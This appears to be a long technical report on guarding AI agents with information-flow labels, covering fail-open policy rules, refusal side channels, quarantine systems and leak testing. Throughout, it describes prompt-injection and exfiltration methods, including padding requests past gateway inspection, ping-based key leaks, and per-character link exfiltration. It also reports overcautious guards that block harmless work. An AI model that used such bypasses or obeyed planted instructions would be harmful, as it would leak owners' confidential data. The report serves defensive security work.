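Ben's summary has to wait even though it turns out to be harmless. Refusing to send Cho the price list is the kind of over-tainting that CaMeL's separate labels avoid.

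If the clean-up program had deleted record 7 instead, the remaining records would have run from 0 to 6 without a gap, and only the stored count would have shown that one was missing.

When the source can't supply the label again, the guard can assign the strictest label, or an authorized person can review the result and label it. Ana's assistant shouldn't choose the label, because it may already be following instructions in the text whose record is missing.

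### How a failed check turns into permission

The same mistake can occur inside a single rule when the guard can't evaluate it. Guan found an example in agentgateway, whose session fault mixed one route's policy with another route's connection. To save memory, the gateway inspected only the first part of a long request. Before version 1.4.0, it gave the rule that part as if it were the whole request, but forwarded the full request to the server.

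Guan tested a gateway rule that denied any request containing a certain text. The gateway blocked a short request containing it. Guan then put enough padding before the text to move it past the inspection limit. The rule matched nothing in the padding, so the forbidden text reached the server.

Version 1.4.0 makes the full request body available to a rule only if the gateway has all of it. If the body is too long, the rule fails with an error. A separate field holds the first part, for rules that need only that, such as a check on the type of a file. This is a real improvement, because a rule can no longer mistake part of a request for the whole. But an error in a Deny rule still doesn't block anything. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization*, part of the project's documentation, explains that the gateway treats an expression it can't evaluate as false:

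| Rule | Normal effect | Effect if the gateway can't evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refuses the request if true | Doesn't refuse |
| Require | Refuses the request unless true | Refuses |
| Allow | Permits the request if true | Doesn't permit, though another Allow rule may |

If an operator has written only Deny rules, the gateway permits every request that those rules don't block. A gateway with a single Deny rule therefore lets an oversized request through if the request causes an error in that rule.

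The documentation gives the example of login tokens that state which service they are for. "Deny if the service isn't mine" and "require that the service is mine" give the same result for every request that carries a token. If a request has no token, both expressions fail, so the Deny rule lets the request through and the Require rule blocks it.

An operator could write Kolluri and colleagues' policy for labels in either form:

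```
deny:    label.integrity == "untrusted" && !(recipient in label.readers)
require: label.integrity == "trusted"   ||   recipient in label.readers
```

The two lines are logically equivalent when the label is present. If it's missing, only the second one stops the email. The second also handles a partial label sensibly. agentgateway's *Release notes* explain that *a* || *b* counts as true if *a* is true, even when *b* causes an error. Without a list of readers, a trusted context would therefore pass, as intended, while an untrusted one would not.

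The newer agentgateway 1.6 rejects MCP requests that exceed the size limit, according to its *Release notes*. This closes the route that Guan used against MCP traffic, but a Deny rule that fails for some other reason still doesn't block the request. The gateway also now rejects content by default when an outside content checker fails while examining a streamed answer, although an operator can restore the old behaviour with the `failOpen` setting.

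Other products have had the same fault. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, describes one in Skipper, a web router from the retailer Zalando. When a request didn't state its length in advance, Skipper gave the policy an empty body and sent the real one to the server, so a policy that banned a certain field would authorise a request containing it. Cloudflare's firewall rules make the problem visible by setting a field called `truncated` to true when only part of a request has been inspected, but this helps only if the person writing the rule remembers to check that field.

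Even a specification written to prevent silent failures can contain them. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft design, requires every component to fail closed and every failure to appear in a log. One component compares a server's current tool descriptions with a stored copy to catch an attacker who changes them. If there is no stored copy, the component saves the current descriptions as the new standard and reports that nothing has changed. After a restart that lost the stored copies, it would accept an attacker's altered description as the original. Another component returns an empty list of known vulnerabilities when it can't reach the database, although it logs the error. In both cases, it would be more accurate to report that the check wasn't done.

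The draft also treats an empty list of permitted tools as permission to use every tool, so an operator whose list failed to load could end up with no restrictions.

### What an alert should contain

A refusal protects the contract, but somebody still has to find out why the record is missing. For Ana's email, the alert could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | Unknown |
| Blocked action | Email from Ana's assistant, to an outside address |
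| Task and epoch | `ana-mail-0412`, epoch 6 |
| Missing | Record 5 of 7 |
| Expected source | Firm's mail server |
| Last confirmed | Stored at 9:14, absent at 10:02 |
| Likely to clear by itself | No, because the record has expired |

Knowing when the guard last confirmed the record narrows the search. An engineer who knows the record existed at 9:14 can check what ran between then and 10:02 and find the clean-up program.

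The alert shouldn't contain the email. In Microsoft's draft, an audit entry includes the parameters of the call, which for an email would include its text. Copying those parameters into an alert could send the contract to a monitoring company that isn't allowed to read it. An identifier is enough for someone with access to look up the rest.

Ana needs to know that the guard held her email because a record was missing, and whether waiting will help. The engineers who run the mail server and the label store need the task, the number and the times. The security team needs to know about gaps that coincide with an attempt to send something outside the firm, or that recur with one source. If one fault affects a thousand tasks, the system should send the engineers one alert with a count, because people who get a thousand alerts soon stop reading them.

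Deciding what to tell the agent when a send is refused is harder. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, agents complied far more often when the refusal explained which rule they had broken. But an agent following planted instructions could use a detailed explanation to learn which reads leave no record. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule when the answer is "tainted", and to give only a general message and a time to retry when it is "unknown".

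### Refusals that attackers provoke

A guard that refuses when it lacks information gives attackers a way to stop legitimate work. *All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us* (Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues, 2013) calls one version of this a poison-pill attack. In its example, a small server receives two numbers and returns the larger. A client sends a pair labelled public but containing numbers labelled secret. The server compares them and tries to return the larger, which would release a secret number on a public channel. Many label-tracking systems of the time responded to such an error by shutting down the whole program, so one malformed request could stop the service for everyone.

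An attacker could do something similar to Ana by emailing her an attachment so large that the labelling step times out. If the guard then froze all her tasks, a stranger could make her lose a day's work.

Hriţcu and colleagues make the error recoverable. In one of their designs, an operation that fails returns a value that records the failure, and the program continues. Anything computed from that value also becomes a failure, while everything else works normally. In Ana's case, the guard should withhold the attachment it couldn't label and give the assistant a note explaining why. The attachment's text never enters the context, so the assistant can still answer the rest of her mail.

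Holding a result before the agent reads it disrupts much less work than refusing sends afterwards, because once unlabelled text is in the context, every later send from that task may be in doubt. Attackers can still cause some refusals, but the procedure limits the damage to delay.

### Refusals that reveal a secret

Refusals can also leak information, because whether the guard refuses may depend on private data. Suppose Cho administers the gateway and receives its alerts. Cho is allowed to read the salary list but not the contract. Cho plants instructions on a web page that Ana's assistant will read. The assistant is instructed to open the contract, open the salary list too if the contract mentions a takeover, and then email Ben a summary.

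If the contract doesn't mention a takeover, the context label is (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) and the email to Ben goes through. If it does, the label becomes (untrusted, {Ana}), and the guard refuses the email and alerts Cho. Cho can then tell whether the contract mentions a takeover without reading it. Each refusal reveals at most one bit, but Cho could repeat this in new tasks. Ten yes-or-no tests are enough to identify one price among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

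Hriţcu and colleagues describe the same leak in a program. The program gives a value one of two labels, depending on a secret bit, and then tries to store the value somewhere that accepts only one of those labels. If the program can catch the error when the store fails, the bit can be determined from whether an error occurred.

Hriţcu and colleagues choose the label before the program looks at the secret. In Ana's case, the host would decide in advance to label the result of the whole step {Ana}, whatever the assistant opens. The guard would then refuse to send it to Ben in both cases, so Cho would learn nothing from the refusal. An error inside the step must also become part of the result, under the same label, rather than escape early. Hriţcu and colleagues used the proof checker Coq to prove that their two designs prevent leaks through labels and errors. The drawback in this example is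 that Ben never gets his summary.

Stefan and colleagues give the error from a failed LIO program that program's current label, and any code that handles the error takes on the label too. An alert could follow the same rule. Cho would learn that the guard had refused something, but only people allowed to read the contract could open the details.

Cho could still learn the bit from an alert's arrival. A firm can weaken this channel by sending administrators daily totals, or close it by choosing administrators who may read everything the guard protects. But delaying alerts means a fault can do damage all day before engineers hear about it the next morning. Urgent alerts about missing records are less of a problem than alerts about taint, because they usually depend on the state of the machines and not on what a document contains.

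A silent refusal wouldn't solve the problem, because Ben could still notice that his summary hadn't arrived and mention it to Cho. Stefan and colleagues describe a similar leak, in which a program runs forever if a confidential review contains certain words, and their proofs don't rule it out. Clearance helps by blocking the read before any secret can influence what happens next.

### Stopping partway through a task

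Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send revised orders to seven suppliers, and it stops after the fourth because a record has disappeared. The other three suppliers are still working from old orders. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, the first four may receive their revised orders twice.

Computer scientists studied how to stop safely in the 1980s. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a method for building reliable systems on a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the failure has a visible effect. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, set out three properties of such a processor in 1984:

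- It halts instead of producing a wrong result that others could see.
- Other processors can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives the failure, and others can read it.

A guard can protect the contract just by halting. The second property ensures that the failure is noticed. A crashed guard can't send an alert about itself, so another component has to detect that it has stopped. The third property lets work continue. If the assistant keeps its list of sent orders in storage that survives a crash, another copy of the assistant can send the remaining three when the missing record returns.

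Schneider also showed how to approximate a fail-stop processor with ordinary ones. To survive *k* failures, *k* + 1 processors run the same program and 2*k* + 1 hold copies of the storage. Surviving one failure therefore takes two processors for the program and three for the storage. If the two running copies try to save different results, the storage rejects the change, signals both to halt and records the failure where others can read it. A firm could run two copies of its guard this way, but it would catch only faults that make their results differ. If both copies read a label store that has lost record 5, they will produce the same wrong answer, so the record numbers are still necessary.

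A perfect fail-stop processor is impossible, because enough failures at once could disable whatever detects them. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) adds that when network delays have no limit, no machine can reliably tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. This matters less for a guard that requires proof. If the firm's mail relay sends a message only after it receives a current approval, it holds the message whenever approval is missing, whatever the reason. A mistaken guess about whether the guard has crashed might delay the mail or trigger a false alert, but it won't release anything.

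Some groups of actions, such as cancelling an order and placing its replacement, do harm if the agent completes only some of them. The guard should check the whole group before the first action. If the agent reads nothing new until the group is finished, the proof stays valid for every action in the group.

### Tracing what a gap has already affected

If the guard catches a gap at the next send, it has prevented the harm, and recovering the record is enough. A gap found later is more serious because the agent may already have saved notes, instructed other agents and scheduled emails. For example, an audit might find that a shell command has been reading files without getting a number, or that a server has been labelling strangers' messages as trusted.

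Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, built a system for this situation. A program on each machine carries every message, result and outside action of the agents there, and logs them in order. A central coordinator combines the logs into a graph of which output influenced which later step. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the system assumes that it used all of them. After an alert about a bad output, Airlock follows the graph forward to everything that the output has reached, and holds those steps. It offers two ways to do so:

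1. **Full quarantine** pauses every affected agent and blocks everything it would send.
2. **The optimised cut** looks for the least disruptive set of holds that still separates the affected agents from every protected action. It might leave an agent running and remove only its permission to control a lamp.

The cut has to allow for time, because a hold that arrives late is useless. Airlock counts a hold only if

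current time + 50 ms + delay to that machine < earliest time of the action

With its default delay of 400 milliseconds, a hold counts only against actions that are more than 450 milliseconds away.

When the alert arrives, the coordinator may not yet have every machine's log. Airlock therefore starts with broad holds where it needs them. It releases the holds it doesn't need only after each machine has confirmed its holds and the coordinator has read that machine's log up to the same point. Until then, it reports the incident as "indeterminate", an example of the third answer in a working system.

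Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's system for communication between agents, and in LangGraph, a kit for building agents. In each run, one agent produced a faulty output that other agents could read.

| Response to the alert | Runs with no affected action after the alert | Unaffected work kept without repeating it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
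| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Using LangGraph's checkpoints eventually completed the work but repeated 25 outside actions, the same problem as suppliers receiving their orders twice. Cancelling queued actions wouldn't have been enough either. Of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when a late alert arrived, the agents had issued only one, and the other 75 came from steps that hadn't run yet.

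The two forms of Airlock performed about equally well when the fault spread slowly. When it spread very fast, the optimised cut kept all of the unaffected work in ten runs, while full quarantine kept 54%. Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 trials in which language models controlled real lamps and announcements in four rooms. With Airlock on, no wrong lamp command or announcement went through after the alert.

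These results are strong, but the researchers included the correct source of the fault in most of the alerts and excluded attackers who try to evade the logging. They also left the assistant's answers to users unprotected in the smart-home tests. In one test with a late alert, the optimised cut blocked every affected lamp command but let through an average of 32.6 affected answers, almost as many as with no defence. EchoLeak sent data out through a displayed answer, so a firm worried about theft would have to protect answers too, and the cut would then keep less of the assistant running.

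Airlock also became overloaded as the system grew. With 63 sites running on two machines, the coordinator fell between 52 and 91 seconds behind. In 22 overloaded runs, Airlock never reported that it had contained the fault and never released a hold too early. But in 21 of those runs, affected actions still went through after the alert. Airlock lets an action proceed unless a hold is in place, so an "indeterminate" answer keeps existing holds but doesn't stop anything else. A guard that required a complete record before each send would have refused to send during the delay, blocking everyone's mail for up to a minute and a half.

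When a result's record is missing, the graph may also have lost the links from that result, which makes its influence harder to trace. If Ana's firm can't establish what result 5 influenced, it has to assume the result influenced everything the task produced afterwards. An administrator can hold the scheduled emails, pause the sub-agents and put the strictest label on the notes until someone has checked them. The notes need this precaution because Airlock doesn't repair an agent's memory. In the smart-home tests with a late alert, the faulty schedule was already in the assistant's memory, and the assistant gave no correct answers under any of the controls.

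## Limiting false refusals without losing protection

Recovering a lost record fixes any refusal that the loss caused. But even a guard with every record still refuses a lot of harmless work, because labels spread further than the information they protect.

### How one outside email restricts a morning's work

Because a context label only tightens, the guard refuses harmless work more and more often as a task goes on. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the established name for this problem, label creep.

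Suppose Ana uses one conversation all morning. Her emails follow Kolluri and colleagues' either-or policy. An action that changes something without sending data, such as deleting a file, has to satisfy "trusted action".

| Time | What the assistant reads | Context label | Harmless work the guard now refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ana's request | trusted, public | None |
| 9:05 | An outsider's email | untrusted, public | Deleting an old draft |
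| 9:20 | Contract 17 | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} | Also sending Cho the public price list |
| 9:40 | The salary list | untrusted, {Ana} | Also sending Ben the minutes he asked for |

The guard would have allowed all three actions if the outsider's email, which may have asked only about opening hours, had not made the context untrusted.

Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, using an agent with a single context label. With no attack under way, turning on the policy checks reduced the agent's completion rate on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

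### What approvals cost

An operator can have the guard refer doubtful emails to Ana instead of refusing them. If her assistant sends 200 emails a day, she gets 20 prompts a day when the guard refers 10% of them and 4 when it refers 2%.

Suppose also that one message in 1,000 is a theft and that the guard refers every theft to Ana. Over five days, she would have to spot one theft among 100 prompts at the higher rate, or among 20 at the lower rate. All these numbers are illustrative.

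The 93% approval rate that Kim and colleagues cite doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. But if Ana approved thefts at that rate, she would stop only 7% of the thefts the guard caught.

Zhong and colleagues argue that constant prompts lead people to approve without reading or to abandon the product. Some people turn the prompts off. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a planted support ticket made the code editor Cursor leak passwords and keys. The attack worked only if the developer had disabled approvals for the ticket server or switched on a mode that minimises them.

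Exempting actions that seem harmless is also risky. Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`, which tests a network connection. Planted instructions could make the agent read secret keys and leak them in the address that `ping` looked up. The safer way to reduce approval requests is to stop labels from spreading where they don't need to.

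### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues designed Fides to keep restricted text out of the planning model's context:

1. A tool returns a result with labels on its fields, and Fides compares each label with the context label.
2. Fides shows the planner any field that wouldn't tighten the context label. It stores every other field in a variable and shows only a name, such as `#read_emails_0.subject`.
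3. The planner can use that name in a later call. Fides inserts the text just before making the call, and the text keeps its own label.
4. To learn something about hidden text, the planner can send a question to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable.
5. If the planner has to read a variable itself, it can open it, and the context then takes on the variable's label.

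Unlike CaMeL's planner, which writes a whole program in advance, the Fides planner chooses each call after the previous one has finished.

Suppose Ana asks the agent to send Ben a summary of her three newest emails. The separate model writes the summary, and the planner sends it to Ben without reading it. The decision to write to Ben came from Ana's request, so "trusted action" passes even though the summary is untrusted. An attacker could still use one of the emails to make the separate model write a false or empty summary.

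Other tasks depend on what the hidden text says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar only if an email asks for one. Here the planner can demand a yes-or-no answer. Constrained decoding, a technique that lets a model output only text in a given format, enforces the limit. Fides adds the format to the label, ordered by how much information it can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

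A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted free text. An outsider might still get a fake meeting into Ana's calendar, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction to open the contract.

This label doesn't record how many answers were given, because the join of two yes/no labels is still yes/no. Repeated questions could therefore reveal a private price bit by bit, so a careful policy should also limit the number of questions about each source.

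### How well Fides worked

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four settings, and Costa and colleagues combined them with 36 attacker goals. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used that field. The table gives completion rates with GPT-4o and no attack, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
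| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o, Fides with checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Fides therefore recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are now old, so the checks would probably reduce a current model's completion rate by less.

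Travel was the exception because its policy let many tools run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not hinder the ordinary agent there. GPT-4o also handled variables badly. With o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Without checks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent and 21 on Fides, whose planner could still open a variable and obey the instructions inside. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against Fides, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. The checks therefore provide the protection, and hiding text reduces the false refusals they cause. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes Fides as leaving enforcement to the language model, but in Costa and colleagues' design ordinary code performs the checks.

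The tested version hid text only for being untrusted. It didn't use constrained answers or hide text for being private, so the results are no evidence for either feature. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a guard against prompt injection should stop.

### Hiding what the next step doesn't need

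Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, lets the agent read everything at first but hides parts of the conversation before each new step:

1. RTBAS divides the conversation into regions, each with its own label.
2. A screener picks the regions that the next step seems to need.
3. RTBAS joins their labels to get a label for the step.
4. It blanks out every region whose label may not flow to the step's label.
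5. The model proposes a call using what remains. If the step's label breaks the tool's policy, RTBAS asks the user.

At 9:20, when Ana wants to send Cho the price list, the screener should pick her request and the list, both of which are trusted and public. RTBAS then blanks out the outsider's email and the contract, and the message goes to Cho without a confirmation prompt.

The screener can make mistakes without giving a message a false label. If it wrongly leaves out the contract, the task may fail, but the model can't reveal text it never received. If it wrongly includes the contract, Ana gets a needless prompt.

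An attacker still has one indirect way to influence the agent, because the screener reads the attacker's text. Suppose Ben sends Ana a private note telling her to stop paying a supplier, and the supplier's email causes the screener to mark the note as irrelevant. RTBAS would hide the note, and the payment would go ahead with a trusted label. AgentDojo doesn't test this because its attacks target the agent, not the screener.

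Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One prompts a second language model to identify which regions matter. The other measures how strongly a small model's output depends on each region and feeds these measurements to a trained classifier, which was 81% accurate on test data.

On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One possible injection escaped tracking because it was in text labelled as the user's own. In this test, RTBAS skipped forbidden calls without asking the user. When there was no attack, this lowered task completion by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the classifier. Completion was much lower on the Slack tasks, at 22% and 33%, because many of them involve acting on untrusted web pages.

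A second test measured prompts directly, using 37 tasks that involved payments, flights and shopping:

| Method | Needless prompt | Hid private data that the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| Hide all private data | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS, classifier | 16.2% | 10.8% |

When the user approved every request, RTBAS completed 83% of these tasks with the language-model screener and 75% with the classifier. The sample is small, and Zhong and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, but the reduction in needless prompts is large. The language-model screener roughly doubled the running time on banking tasks, from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

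### Releasing data on purpose

Sometimes the label is right but the firm wants to share the data anyway, which requires declassification. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, which lets someone treat untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. In *Agentic AI Defense*, for example, an authorised person clears an invoice number this way.

An attacker will try to trigger such exceptions. Zdancewic and Myers proposed a rule to prevent this, called robust declassification, under which untrusted data must not influence what the system releases. Costa and colleagues point out that requiring "trusted action" alone gives a form of this rule, because one can assume the user intended any release decided in a trusted context.

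If Ana begins the day by writing "send contract 17 to Cho", the decision to release the contract is hers. If the assistant proposes the same email after an outsider has written that Cho urgently needs the contract, the decision may be the outsider's, so the guard should refuse or ask Ana. The guard should write the question to Ana from its own records and mention the outsider's email, because if the assistant wrote it, the outsider could supply a convincing reason for saying yes.

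The choice of document and recipient also has to come from a trusted source. Suppose Ana approves sending "the file they need" to a client. If the client's email determines which file that is, the client, not Ana, has chosen what to release.

Only someone with authority over the data should authorise its release, and not every reader has that authority. Ana may read the contract, but if it belongs to Ben's department, her approval shouldn't be enough to release it. When text draws on several records, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* requires the recipient to be authorised for all of them. A summary of the contract and the salary list would need both owners' consent.

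When several services hold copies of the contract, the safest release allows one revision to be sent to one recipient once. Before the email leaves, the guard should mark the release as used in a record that every copy of the gateway checks. The copies on Ana's laptop and in the document cache keep the label {Ana, Ben}. Cho's copy arrives with the label {Ana, Ben, Cho}, so Cho's assistant can't forward it to a supplier.

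A weekly report may justify a longer-lasting release. The release needs an end date and one service that holds its current status. Each guard needs to check that status before every send.

### Letting a separate model approve messages

Owners can't review every message to an unfamiliar recipient, so FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses a language model to review some of them. Code outside the agent intercepts every outgoing call and tracks which protected records may have influenced it. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model receives only those records and the proposed message, and outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

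The researchers tested FlowSeal against people who trick an assistant without planting commands. In one attack, the attacker shares a list of true and false facts about someone's health and asks the assistant to delete the errors. The assistant writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves reveal which facts are true. This attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items when the assistant had only a prompt telling it to check identity and consent, and 2.3% with FlowSeal.

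FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best prompt-based defence's 75.9%. Most of these completions depended on the separate model's judgement. When the researchers replaced that judgement with a fixed answer of "BLOCKED", FlowSeal completed no harmless tasks, partly because the simulated data owners ignored requests for permission. With a fixed answer of "SAFE", 24.9% of sensitive items leaked in an attack that used a shared page.

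FlowSeal was also overcautious. When owners were willing to consent, it completed 32.7% of legitimate disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for four prompt-based defences, because its agent asked for consent less often. The researchers prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers "SAFE". They also exclude prompt injection, but an attacker who controlled the agent could try to write messages that fool the separate model too.

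### Whole-context labels or inferred influence

Some researchers try to infer which sources influenced an action, rather than accept that a model's output has to carry the labels of everything in its context.

*Ghost in the Agent* does this with NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after a task. It searches each outgoing call for a source's exact words, similar wording or similar meaning. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the source.

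The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which involved real influence. It raised false alarms in 16 of the 200 scenarios without influence (8%) and missed 13 of the 200 with it (6.5%). Their version of Fides raised 106 false alarms (53%) and missed 92 cases (46%).

The false alarms are good evidence of over-tainting, but the misses are weaker evidence about whole-context labels. The researchers used Fides to detect paths from sources to sinks, and it lost its records between sessions. It also flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent kits, which accounts for 40 of the 92 misses and looks like a set-up problem.

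When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the cases NeuroTaint had flagged, all 16 false alarms disappeared, but the number of missed cases rose from 13 to 21.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses inferred labels to block actions as they happen. A language model labels requests with risks such as "credential access" or "external send". Fixed rules then carry the labels between agents, hold irreversible actions and block forbidden combinations. On four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, with false positive rates of 4.6% to 7.2%. Using 14 kinds of label instead of seven cut attack success further, to 8.9%, but raised the false positive rate from 5.9% to 7.4%.

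If the sources have the right labels and no record is missing, whole-context labelling guarantees that an attacker can't loosen the context label, whatever the text says. When a model assigns the labels, the attacker's text can influence them, so these error rates don't provide the same guarantee. Dai and colleagues call their guarantee "conditional determinism", because the rules give a predictable result only once the model has produced its labels. Attacks designed to hide or split the evidence succeeded 22.7% of the time on average, and the strongest general jailbreak succeeded 32.3% of the time.

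An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 12.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.873⁵, or about 49%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but a defense that usually works is a poor substitute for a rule that holds every time.

Inference is safest where its mistakes can't make a label less restrictive. RTBAS meets this condition for text that the model reads, because it hides from the model whatever the screener leaves out. Ana's firm could also run NeuroTaint on a week of refused emails to find out which outside messages had no effect on those emails. If most refusals followed routine questions from customers, the firm could handle those questions in a separate task with its own context. Cho would then get the price list without any change to the guard's rules.

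## Testing for lost labels and silent failures

Ana's gateway applied a correct policy and still let the contract out, so a firm can't establish that its guard works by reading the configuration. It has to test the whole system, in roughly this order:

1. Put a unique marker value, called a canary, in every private source.
2. Run ordinary tasks with no attacker, and search every sink for the canaries.
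3. Run the same tasks with planted instructions.
4. Have a script request forbidden sends directly, in case the model declines to.
5. Repeat these steps while deliberately breaking the label records.
6. Count the results separately for each kind of fault.

### Planting canaries

Each canary should appear in only one source. If Ana's contract contains the reference `KX7-93fa20` and that text turns up in an outsider's inbox, the tester knows which document leaked. The canary should also look realistic, because a model may treat "TEST-SECRET" differently from a real price or password. Some canaries will reach people who are allowed to see them, so the tester needs a list of who may receive each one.

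The search has to cover displayed answers, requested web addresses, shared tickets and saved notes as well as outgoing mail. It should use what each service received, since an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) scores each run from the stored state of the services and a trace, and checks its measures on cases with known answers. Ana's firm could check its search the same way by turning off the guard, emailing a canary to an outside test account and confirming that the search finds it.

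A vague definition of a leak can spoil the results. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), the original scoring rule depended on the run's test condition as well as on what the agent did. When the researchers rechecked the recorded actions, they reclassified 58 supposed attacks or attempted hijacks as authorised work, which left three real transfers of protected data and one hijack attempt.

### Secrets that move without an attacker

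*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry secrets from one tool to another when nobody is attacking. The agents had eight MCP servers, covering files, Git, a knowledge graph, a database, web fetching, the time, a shell and a browser. The researchers planted fake passwords and access keys as canaries, then searched the arguments of later tool calls for them.

Of the 147 tasks, 108 carried a risk of moving a secret, 27 resembled those but didn't direct the agent towards secrets, and 12 were harmless controls. Five models ran the tasks in several versions of the environment, which produced 3,615 traces.

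Some tasks required copying a secret, such as "Copy everything to project_beta/". Others asked for a report or summary that could have left it out. The main measure, policy-violating propagation, counts only the runs in which the agent copied a secret it could have omitted:

| Model | Policy-violating propagation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
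| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

The data path mattered even more than the model, and an average over all paths would hide this. GPT-5.4 carried a secret along in 29 of 39 runs when it moved information from web pages into local files or databases, but in only 1 of 39 when it wrote documentation from files. These counts include tasks that required copying, but the browser path was also the worst among tasks that didn't, at 66.7%.

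The rates measure movement between tools, not theft. For example, a password copied from an internal web page into the same user's database crosses a boundary between tools, but a guard that checks sets of permitted readers might rightly allow it.

Detailed instructions about what to redact cut GPT-5.4's policy-violating rate from 13.9% to 0.3% without reducing the number of tasks it completed. They worked less well on MiniMax-M2.7, where overall propagation in one environment fell from 50.9% to 26.9%.

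Li and colleagues also tried a live taint guard on the browser path, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39 pairs of runs. The guard blocked 49 writes and reduced the share of runs that moved a secret from 79.5% to 51.3%, while task completion stayed about the same. This is a real improvement, but the guard isn't ready to protect a contract, because secrets still moved in about half the runs on this path, which is its hardest.

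In a larger comparison of 387 pairs, the rate fell from 40.1% to 4.7%. This is weaker evidence because the two sets of runs were three months apart and most pairs used differently worded prompts. All 18 remaining failures were on the browser path, where secrets also arrived through the web-fetching tool, and the guard didn't register that tool's results as a source. An inventory of sources would have exposed the gap. The researchers have withdrawn an earlier claim that the guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models, because the guarded runs had used only one model.

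### What a search for exact text misses

MCPHunt detects a whole canary or a piece of at least ten characters, so it misses a secret that the agent has paraphrased, encoded or summarised. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers had a language model judge 150 traces in which an agent had read a secret but the search had found nothing. The model flagged 12 (8%). Four revealed fragments of a value, and eight mentioned only what kind of secret existed or where it was. None contained a complete canary.

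Exact matching therefore seems adequate for ordinary work, though this estimate depends on a single judge. It's much less adequate against an attacker. ZombieAgent, for example, used one link per character, so no single request would have contained a canary. A tester can catch some disguised canaries by searching for common encodings and by joining all requests sent to the same site before searching.

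Detecting paraphrased leaks requires a different test. Suppose that in half the runs the contract says a deal closes in March, and in the other half it says September. The tester gives the outgoing messages to someone who doesn't know which version the agent read and asks them to guess the month. If the guesses beat chance over many runs, the information is getting out, however it is worded. This adapts Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test to agents whose output varies from run to run. It also detects implicit flows, which many guards aren't designed to stop, so the firm should decide beforehand whether those count as leaks.

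### Testing the guard when the model behaves well

An empty search may only mean that the agent never tried to send anything. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested two access-control systems with live models and planted instructions. The instructions reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's action. This is good evidence of how the model responds to those attacks, but it doesn't show whether the controls work. In separate tests, Liu used a script that issued the forbidden request every time. Ana's firm can do the same with a script that reads email 881, opens the contract and tries to send it to the outsider.

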